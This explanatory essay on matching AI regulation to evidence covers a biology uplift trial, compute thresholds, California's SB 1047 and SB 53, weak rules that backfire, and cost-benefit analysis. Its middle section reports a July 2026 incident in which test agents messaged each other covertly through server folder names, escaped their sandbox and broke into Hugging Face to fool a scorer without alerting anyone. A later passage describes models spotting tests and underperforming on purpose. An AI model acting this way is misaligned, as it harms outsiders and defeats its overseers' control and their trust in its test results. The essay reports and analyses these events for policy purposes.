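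The trial covers only some of the four steps for assessing marginal risk. The internet-only group is a good measure of what novices could do without AI, and comparing the groups gives a rough estimate of what AI adds. But the trial provides no evidence about existing defenses, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. It also tested models from summer 2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

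The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, which is a reason to check the methods. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who scored the work did not know who had used AI, so the funder had little opportunity to influence the result.

This evidence justifies funding larger trials with current models and requiring developers to test for biological misuse. It would not justify a ban based on the claim that chatbots already enable beginners to make viruses. It doesn't justify dismissing the risk either, because the interval includes an effect large enough to matter and the models have improved since then.

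### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence is different for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they fail to stop it. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

There are two detailed accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

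OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that proves success. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit that way. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

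On July 8 an OpenAI agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in the folder names of an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet through weaknesses in the same server and found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. On July 11 one of them uploaded a dataset that tricked Hugging Face's systems into revealing confidential data, and hundreds of others joined in. By July 13, when Hugging Face locked them out, they had gained administrator-level access to one group of its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

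About 700 agents took part in the attack. That is at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but 58% of those that used the message board. Among the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. Someone could make the behavior look rare by citing the first percentage or typical by citing the last. None of these percentages measures how likely an ordinary customer's agent would be to do the same.

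The two accounts also differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An AI-assisted review of 100 agents found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications carefully, so the safest conclusion is that both motives were common.

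The independent account gives stronger evidence of what happened than of why. The investigators read messages and reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, but had to rely for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not run the other, an unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. It would be sensible for any law that relies on incident investigations to require this.

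### Two readings of the break-in

Many people blamed the company more than the agents. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models escaped because "someone left the door open." She thinks OpenAI described its own failure in a way that advertised its models' power, and that this steers lawmakers toward the wrong remedies.

OpenAI's own timeline supports much of her case. Agents had been leaving one another notes on the package server since May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the responders on call advised that it could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI replaced it and resumed the tests two days later, and within another four days agents were inside Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the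 company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Later evidence contradicts a stronger version of this reading, which holds that the agents did not think they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they may not have thought of their work as cheating, and Townhall, a conservative news site, quoted a software executive who said that the models "did exactly what they were told to do." But the instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and the agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

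Townhall also claimed that OpenAI engineers saw what was happening and let the test continue. The closest event in OpenAI's report is the June 27 decision, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That decision was a serious mistake, but it is different from watching the attack and doing nothing.

The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The poor sandbox (the isolated test environment) explains how the agents could get out, and their conduct explains why they tried. A better sandbox would probably have stopped them, but better-behaved agents would have stayed inside even a bad one. A few agents did hold back. One recognized the attack as malicious and refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. The agents only wanted to pass a test, but that does not settle much, because worries about loss of control are largely about systems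 that pursue an ordinary goal by means nobody authorized.

If the break-in was mainly a containment failure, it is evidence that a leading developer can lose track of dangerous tests for weeks. Klonick wants rules that require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. She points out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did here. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident by seeking containment language in that bill.

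If the agents' conduct was the larger problem, the incident also supports rules on how developers train models and test their behavior. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot." OpenAI accepts that the agents were misaligned, meaning they acted against their developer's intentions, but calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It says adding the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about deployed products, but it comes from the company's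 own test and needs an outside check.

The break-in shows that AI agents can carry out a complex attack without human direction. It also weakens the claim that developers will notice such an attack in time. It is not evidence, on either reading, that AI will cause mass deaths. Nobody died, and the investigators' terms excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse.

The incident is better evidence of a need for detection than of a need for an emergency shutdown power. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. But OpenAI could already stop its tests, and did so soon after it understood the problem. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

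### How much evidence should come before law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma." AI can advance faster than researchers can study its effects. A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for firm evidence may get it only after people have been hurt.

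*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that governments should base AI policy on the best available evidence and adopt policies that produce more of it. This guards against writing laws around whichever danger is in the news. A bad rule can also be hard to remove. Klonick gives the example of cookie notices on websites, which people know do little good but which have survived because it is hard to build political support for replacing an existing rule.

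Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to the wider movement for evidence-based rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof can delay needed rules and lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They think AI law should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

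The Hugging Face case supports part of their argument. From May until mid-July, nearly all the evidence that agents were communicating and escaping controls was inside OpenAI. A legislature that insisted on public proof would have had to wait for the company to publish facts its own managers did not yet understand, so a high standard of proof can delay good rules. In the biology trial, however, the measured effect was well below what experts had expected, which shows how a low standard can lead legislators to base a law on a mistaken forecast.

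Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can count past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of one. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

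With about eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Experts' estimates span a range at least that wide, and nobody can check which is right, so whoever chooses the number can make almost any rule look essential or pointless.

This is a good reason not to base a cost calculation mainly on an extinction probability. It is a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since a risk that nobody can measure is not necessarily small. The objection is also weak against rules aimed at harms with better evidence. For example, the events of July 2026 are evidence for a containment standard, which would be worth considering even if the chance of extinction were zero.

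California's advisers proposed responding to the dilemma by using law to generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who examine models, and that governments set up a system for reporting harmful events. These measures should help even if the feared disaster never happens, because reports of ordinary failures are useful too. The advisers did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

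How much evidence such a law would produce depends on its details. If it had required OpenAI to report only harm to outsiders, the company would have had no known harm to report until July 20. If it had also covered serious near misses, such as agents taking administrator control of an internal server, a report would have been due in early July. The law should specify who will analyze the reports and require companies to report the number of agent runs as well as incidents, so that officials can calculate incident rates.

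The first clear proof of a risk might be a catastrophe, so gathering evidence is not enough. A legislature can also decide in advance what finding would trigger a stricter rule. For biology, the trigger might be two independent trials in which current models at least double novices' success rate. Advocates and opponents would then have to argue about the standard before they knew which side the results would favor.

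### Matching the rule to the evidence

The evidence a rule needs depends on its cost and on how easily the legislature could undo it. The scale below is a starting point, and reasonable people could set its thresholds differently.

| Strength of the evidence | Rules it can usually support | How to keep the rule reversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible:** models, analogies or forecasts describe a credible route to harm | Disclosure, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | An expiry date, so that the legislature must renew the rule |
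| **Demonstrated ability:** tests show that a model can do something dangerous, but the effect in practice is uncertain | Compulsory testing, audits, security standards for risky experiments | Regular reviews of the tests and of which models they cover |
| **Documented effect:** a well-investigated incident or repeated trials show a substantial marginal risk | Binding containment standards, liability for harm to outsiders, temporary suspension of a particular model | Suspensions that lapse unless officials justify an extension |
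| **Strong and convergent:** several independent kinds of evidence point to severe harm, and milder rules have failed or clearly would | Licensing before release, outright bans | A stated procedure for lifting the restriction |

On this scale, the evidence that chatbots help novices make viruses counts as demonstrated ability, because models do well in computer-based tests but their effect on novices' laboratory work remains uncertain. Agents escaping a developer's controls and attacking another company is a documented effect. Human extinction through AI is at most plausible, so it can justify research and reporting but can't justify a ban on its own.

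A rule's type doesn't determine where it belongs in the table. A two-week suspension of one model may cost less than a permanent audit requirement for the whole industry, so it could be justified by weaker evidence.

Harms can be irreversible too, which is the best argument for acting on weaker evidence than the table suggests. If a developer publishes a model's weights and the model later proves able to guide someone in making a pathogen, no law can recall the copies. Once tests show a dangerous ability, a short delay for testing before publication could be justified even if no one has used that ability yet. But people who rely on this argument should have to explain how the harm would happen and what finding would change their minds. Otherwise they could justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

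## Whether the rule would reduce the risk

Strong evidence of a risk doesn't show that a particular rule would reduce it. For a rule to work, five things have to happen:

1. **Coverage:** the rule applies to the people whose conduct creates the risk.
2. **Compliance:** those people obey it.
3. **Change in conduct:** obeying makes them do something they would not have done anyway.
4. **Effect:** the new conduct lowers the risk.
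5. **No displacement:** the risk does not move somewhere else.

An analyst can put a rough percentage on each link in this chain and multiply them. Suppose a rule makes developers test their models, the developers it covers create 80% of the risk, and 80% of that risk comes from developers who will comply. Of the compliant developers' share, 80% comes from models that would otherwise go untested, and testing prevents 80% of the harm from those models. Risk that moves elsewhere cancels 20% of this reduction, leaving 80%. The rule then removes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the risk, or about 33%, although every link looked fairly strong.

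Each estimate has to take the earlier ones into account, because the companies most willing to comply are often already doing what the rule requires. In the invented country, seven of the ten developers would have tested anyway, so testing is new for only 30%. If all ten pose equal risk and the other four links stay at 80%, the rule removes only about 12% of the risk.

The weakest link deserves the most attention. If four links each have a 95% chance of holding and one has a 10% chance, the rule removes about 8% of the risk. Perfecting the four strong links would raise that only to 10%, while improving the weak one to 50% would raise it to 41%. The rule doesn't have to reach a fixed percentage to be worthwhile, since removing even a tenth of a very large risk may justify a rule that imposes little burden.

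### Coverage: regulating models or companies

Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

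Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California, wrote that a useful threshold is a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure.

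No research shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ training operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the threshold's supporters in California meant it as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the threshold.

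Since then, compute used after training has made training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability might take 10²⁶ training operations in one design but only 10²⁴ in another that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for a first screening, but not enough on their own.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as of April 2025. They forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's lower threshold. The forecast assumes that computing power devoted to AI keeps growing about fourfold a year. If the forecast is roughly right, an agency that planned to examine a handful of models will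 have to examine dozens, most of them well behind the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a rule could address risks that aren't tied to any single model, such as a thief stealing a training method, an employee sabotaging safety systems or a group of small models working together.

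In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, duties that began at release would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the agents. But a rule covering OpenAI as a company could have set standards for the test, whichever models took part.

California's law, SB 53, combines the two approaches. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, some duties apply to everyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but most apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Four invented companies show how the choice of trigger changes who is covered.

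| Company | Compute above 10²⁶ | Research spending above $1 billion | SB 53's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion on research, $15 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded startup: 2 × 10²⁶ operations, $2 billion on research, $50 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Large firm linking many small models: 5 × 10²⁵ operations at most, $3 billion on research, $30 billion in revenue | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
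| Small firm training a model on a stronger model's answers: 10²⁴ operations, $40 million on research, $20 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The spending trigger does best here, but it has weaknesses. A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their answer is weaker for the small firm in the last row. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate models well behind the frontier if those models become able to help people make biological weapons.

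Maldonado would base coverage on dangerous capabilities and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update the definition. This is closer to the law's purpose, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would reward developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Experts also disagree about how to measure many of those capabilities. The EU's law is a compromise. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page reproducing part of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials can therefore cover some models that the threshold wrongly excludes, provided they learn about them.

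### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener based on a compute threshold. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms," which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose carelessness caused such a harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill also required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled. Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether to let AI make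 it easier.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve or that the state had no role. As Newsom explained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), his objections were to the design:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous or more so. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security."
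- It ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

The objection about small models is a fair criticism of the bill's coverage, and o1-mini had appeared that same month. But incomplete coverage justifies a veto only if the covered part isn't worth having or the gap does harm. A false sense of security could make matters worse, for example if officials stopped watching small models, but Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

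His point about settings is stronger for some harms than for others. A system can do much more damage screening job applicants than sorting photographs. But a model that can help design a weapon has that ability even if most of its customers use it to write emails. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can do little about problems a developer introduced during training, such as a tendency to deceive.

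Rules based on use can also be very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform's software decides who sees the ad. The bill exempted small businesses from the duties it placed on users of AI, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could still have covered some of them.

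The call for better evidence led to the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Then, in 2025, California enacted SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but added the revenue test and dropped SB 1047's approach to liability. So the state mostly responded to the veto by asking less of developers, and did little about the smaller models that Newsom had said might be just as dangerous.

### Compliance and what it changes

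A company is more likely to obey a rule if someone can detect violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the governments it examined rely on developers to report their own training compute, and none has an independent technical way to check. Honest companies could also disagree about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or count the work twice when a training run fails and restarts. A developer just above the threshold would have an incentive to choose the lower figure.

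Companies can comply fully with a rule and still change very little. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that they must review the plan every year and publish any material changes, with their reasons, within 30 days. Suppose a test on Friday shows that a model can find serious new software flaws, and the company wants to release it on Monday. If the plan requires a delay, the law may well prevent the Monday release. But if the company can rewrite the plan over the weekend and publish the change and its reasons a few weeks later, the main restraint is the prospect of bad publicity.

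A useful check on any duty is to ask what a company would have to do differently the week after the law took effect. If the company would only have to publish a document it already has, the duty may help outsiders without making the company's models any safer.

### Tests that give useful information

Many AI safety rules require developers to test their models. Testing reduces risk only if the results are accurate and someone acts on them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026, examines how much testing a regulator should demand. Carlos Mougan and Lauritz Morlock of the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, wrote it with 20 other researchers. They apply a principle of EU law under which an official measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

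To give useful information about the risk, a test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in a model's performance, measure something connected to the harm and follow sound scientific methods. If every new model passes a test easily, the test can't detect when one model is much more capable than another.

A test is "necessary", in the narrow sense used here, if no less burdensome test works at least as well. If one test costs $50,000 and another costs $500,000, and both identify 60% of dangerous models, the expensive one is unnecessary. A third test that costs $2 million and identifies 85% is necessary, because no cheaper test does as well. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the money is a question of balance, which depends on how dangerous the model might be and how much the company can afford.

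Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones when the results are worrying or unclear. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

- **HonestCyberEval** points the model toward the flawed code, so it is cheap to run and much easier than a real attack. A model that fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice, but passing is only weak evidence of danger.
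- **BountyBench** more closely resembles a security expert's work, and takes more effort to set up.
- **CyberGym** has the largest and most varied set of flaws. It gives the firmest results and appears to cost the most.

Screening models first could save a great deal of money. Running a $2 million test on 20 models would cost $40 million. Running a $50,000 screening test on all 20, then the $2 million test on only five, would cost $11 million.

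The method depends on measuring how informative a test is and deciding when two tests are equally good, and Mougan and colleagues say researchers still need ways to do both. They also don't examine what happens after a bad result. If a law requires excellent tests but lets developers ignore the results, the tests may do little to improve safety.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of ordinary sessions, but recognizes three out of four tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate will be 0.5%, a quarter of the true figure. This also weakens the argument for cheap screening, since a model that recognizes a test might fail it on purpose to look less capable than it is. A law can reduce the problem by requiring realistic tests, keeping some of them secret and checking the results against how models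 behave after release. It should not treat a single passed test as proof of safety.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule can also shift risk elsewhere. If it requires tests only before release, developers may delay release and use a powerful model internally for longer. SB 53 guards against this to some extent. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

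Displacement can even leave a product less safe than it would have been with no safety rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen using a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of companies that anticipate one another's choices. In the model, a general-purpose developer first builds an AI system and decides how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, can then improve either. Customers pay more for a safer, better-performing product, and the two companies share the revenue.

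In the simplest example, each company receives half the revenue. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's spending on safety equals the square of the amount it adds. A company's profit from safety is therefore:

profit = ½ × total safety − (the company's own contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.50. Each earns ½ × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875. Suppose the government then requires the finished product to have at least 0.40 units of safety and holds only the specialist responsible. The product already exceeds that minimum, so the rule looks harmless.

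But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the developer contributes nothing. In that case, the developer earns ½ × 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than it earned before. The specialist provides the full 0.40 to satisfy the law and has no reason to go further, so total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The table applies the same formula to other minimums.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the finished product | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Total safety |
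|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In the last row, both companies also earn more than they did without regulation (0.21 instead of 0.1875). Each wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs follow this kind of quadratic formula and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance anyway, some weak rule aimed at the specialist will backfire. The rule's minimum has to be at or below the level the product would have reached without regulation. A rule that binds both companies can also backfire if it puts most of the burden on the specialist, but a rule that binds only the developer does not. In simulations, letting the companies renegotiate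 their revenue split did not eliminate the problem.

The result depends on several simplifications. The formal analysis assumes one developer and one specialist, so neither can lose business to a safer competitor. It also assumes that everyone obeys the law or leaves the market, that safety is a single number, and that the specialist can add whatever safety the developer left out. In practice, a hospital software company may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from somebody else's model, and adapting a model can make it less safe. The proof shows that regulation can backfire under these assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much safety is lost in real markets.

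The model is therefore most useful as a warning about rules that regulate only the companies using AI. It gives less reason to worry about frontier laws such as SB 53, which bind the original developer. When a bill puts the duty on downstream companies, an analyst should find out what the developer does for safety now and whether it could stop.

### Alternatives to a rule

A rule should also do better than other ways of reducing the same risk. One is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Companies can then choose their own precautions, and officials don't have to know in advance which ones work best.

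Liability is weaker against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so precautions costing up to that much could be worthwhile. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm, or that the developer was careless. Compulsory insurance could help with the company's limited ability to pay, though insurers would find it hard to price something that has never happened.

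Governments can also reward companies for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, a tax break for customers who buy certified systems, priority for government contracts and a presidential medal. Arbel argues that these incentives are easier to pass than mandates while Washington is hostile to regulation. They could also help show which safety practices work. Courts could then treat the best of these practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, so incentives could make liability more effective.

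The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. The companies already had money, and the Act's credit affected where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar push, and says OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had at the time but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

A company could claim the credit for work that mainly makes its models more capable, since more capable models also tend to score better on many safety tests. Arbel proposes audits and doubts that companies would devise elaborate schemes to collect a modest subsidy, but they wouldn't need to. Much research improves both safety and capability, so a company could collect the subsidy for research it had already planned by labeling it as safety work. A testing rule has the same weakness when most developers already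 test.

Some of the evidence for rewards needs the same caution. Arbel notes that workplaces in a federal program recognizing good safety practices have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But workplaces that are already safer are more likely to join, so the program may have caused only a small part of that difference.

Rewards are most useful when nobody yet knows what good practice is, and liability works well for harms a company could afford to pay for. The case for mandatory rules is strongest when the possible damage exceeds what any company could pay and at least one precaution is known to help. Containing dangerous tests is a good candidate for a mandatory rule, because a single escape could do enormous damage and better isolation would make an escape less likely.

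### Correcting a rule that proves wrong

Some estimates in the chain will be wrong, so a good regulation includes a way to revise it. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to show that the law worked, instead of opponents having to assemble a majority to repeal it. However, a useful law may lapse because the legislature is deadlocked or busy, and companies may put off expensive improvements if they expect the law to disappear. A review clause is milder, since it requires an evaluation but leaves the law in force.

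If a law's threshold is adjustable, officials can correct it without reopening the rest of the law. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) say in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a compute threshold should come with a way to update it. The European Commission can change the EU's figure by delegated act, which amends technical details without a new law. California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to assess the law's definitions every year, but Maldonado points out that this is only a reassessment. An outdated number could therefore stay in force after officials had identified the problem.

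A legislature could make the adjustment automatic by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep an agency's workload fairly steady, but a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would be covered. A later run of 10²⁸ operations would raise the threshold to 10²⁷ and exempt that model, even if it could still help someone carry out a serious attack. The law could prevent this by keeping a model covered until tests showed it posed little risk.

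If an agency can adjust a threshold, companies have a reason to lobby it, so the agency should have to publish its reasons and evidence for each change. The law should specify from the start what information reviewers will need. A five-year law might require incident reports from the first year and an independent evaluation in the fourth, comparing developers' conduct with their conduct before the law passed. Legislators would then have a year to decide whether to renew it.

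## Total costs and total benefits

A rule can remove a third of a serious risk and still cost more than the harm it prevents. Cost-benefit analysis checks for this by expressing the rule's costs and benefits in dollars. The costs include everything people give up because of the rule, not only money. The benefits are mostly the harms it prevents.

### Building the estimate

Take an invented federal rule for ten frontier developers. They must isolate dangerous experiments from the internet and finish a set of safety tests before each major release. An analyst would go through six steps:

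1. Set the baseline. Full compliance costs each developer $50 million a year, but the average developer would have spent $30 million of that anyway. The rule adds $20 million per developer, or $200 million in all.
2. List the alternatives, including no rule, a weaker rule and a stricter one.
3. Add the government's own costs. The agency needs $50 million a year for staff and computing.
4. Estimate the benefits that people lose or receive late. Each developer makes one major release a year, and the rule delays it by a week. If a new model is worth $25 million a week more than the one it replaces, the delays cost $250 million.
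5. Estimate the harm avoided. For each kind of harm, multiply the loss by the fall in its yearly probability, then add the results.
6. Discount costs and benefits that arrive in later years.

The yearly cost is $500 million, and half of it comes from delay. Supporters of a rule tend to forget the cost of delay because it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Opponents can exaggerate it by counting a new model's entire revenue, even though customers can still use the old model while they wait. If a delayed model would have helped doctors save lives, the lives lost during the delay belong among the costs.

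Analysts discount future costs and benefits because people usually prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and because money can earn a return in the meantime. Preventing $1 billion of damage 30 years from now is worth about $552 million today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only $131 million at 7%. For damage five years away, the two values are much closer, at $906 million and $713 million. The choice of rate therefore matters less to someone worried about a disaster this decade than to someone worried about the next generation.

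Payments that only move money from one party to another drop out of the total. If a developer pays a $10 million fine, the Treasury gains what the company loses. Leiserson shows in *Reforming regulation* how misleading this can be. In 2024 the US Treasury acted against a tax-avoidance strategy and expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of that effort, it counted $163 million in lower compliance costs and treated the tax revenue as a transfer. An analysis of a tax on AI companies would leave out the revenue in the same way.

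The alternatives matter because a rule can pass the test and still be the wrong choice. These figures are also invented:

| Option | Yearly cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Incident reporting only | $10 million | $60 million | $50 million |
| Isolation and testing | $500 million | $800 million | $300 million |
| Isolation, testing and a license for every release | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $100 million |

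Licensing would be better than nothing, but it costs $700 million more than isolation and testing alone and prevents only $500 million more harm. Incident reporting has the highest ratio of benefits to costs, but it forgoes most of the available benefit.

### What US agencies must do

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to follow a version of these steps. An agency must identify the problem, consider alternatives that include not regulating, and adopt a rule only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. "Justify" is a looser standard than "exceed," and agencies must also consider effects they cannot put in dollars.

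A rule needs a fuller analysis if its benefits, its costs or its transfers reach $100 million in any single year, according to the Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The agency must quantify costs and benefits as far as it can, compare the rule with feasible alternatives, and send the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

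The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, and the version in force dates from 2003. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts that the office replaced it in 2023, then rescinded the replacement in January 2025 and went back to the old text. Three differences matter for AI rules:

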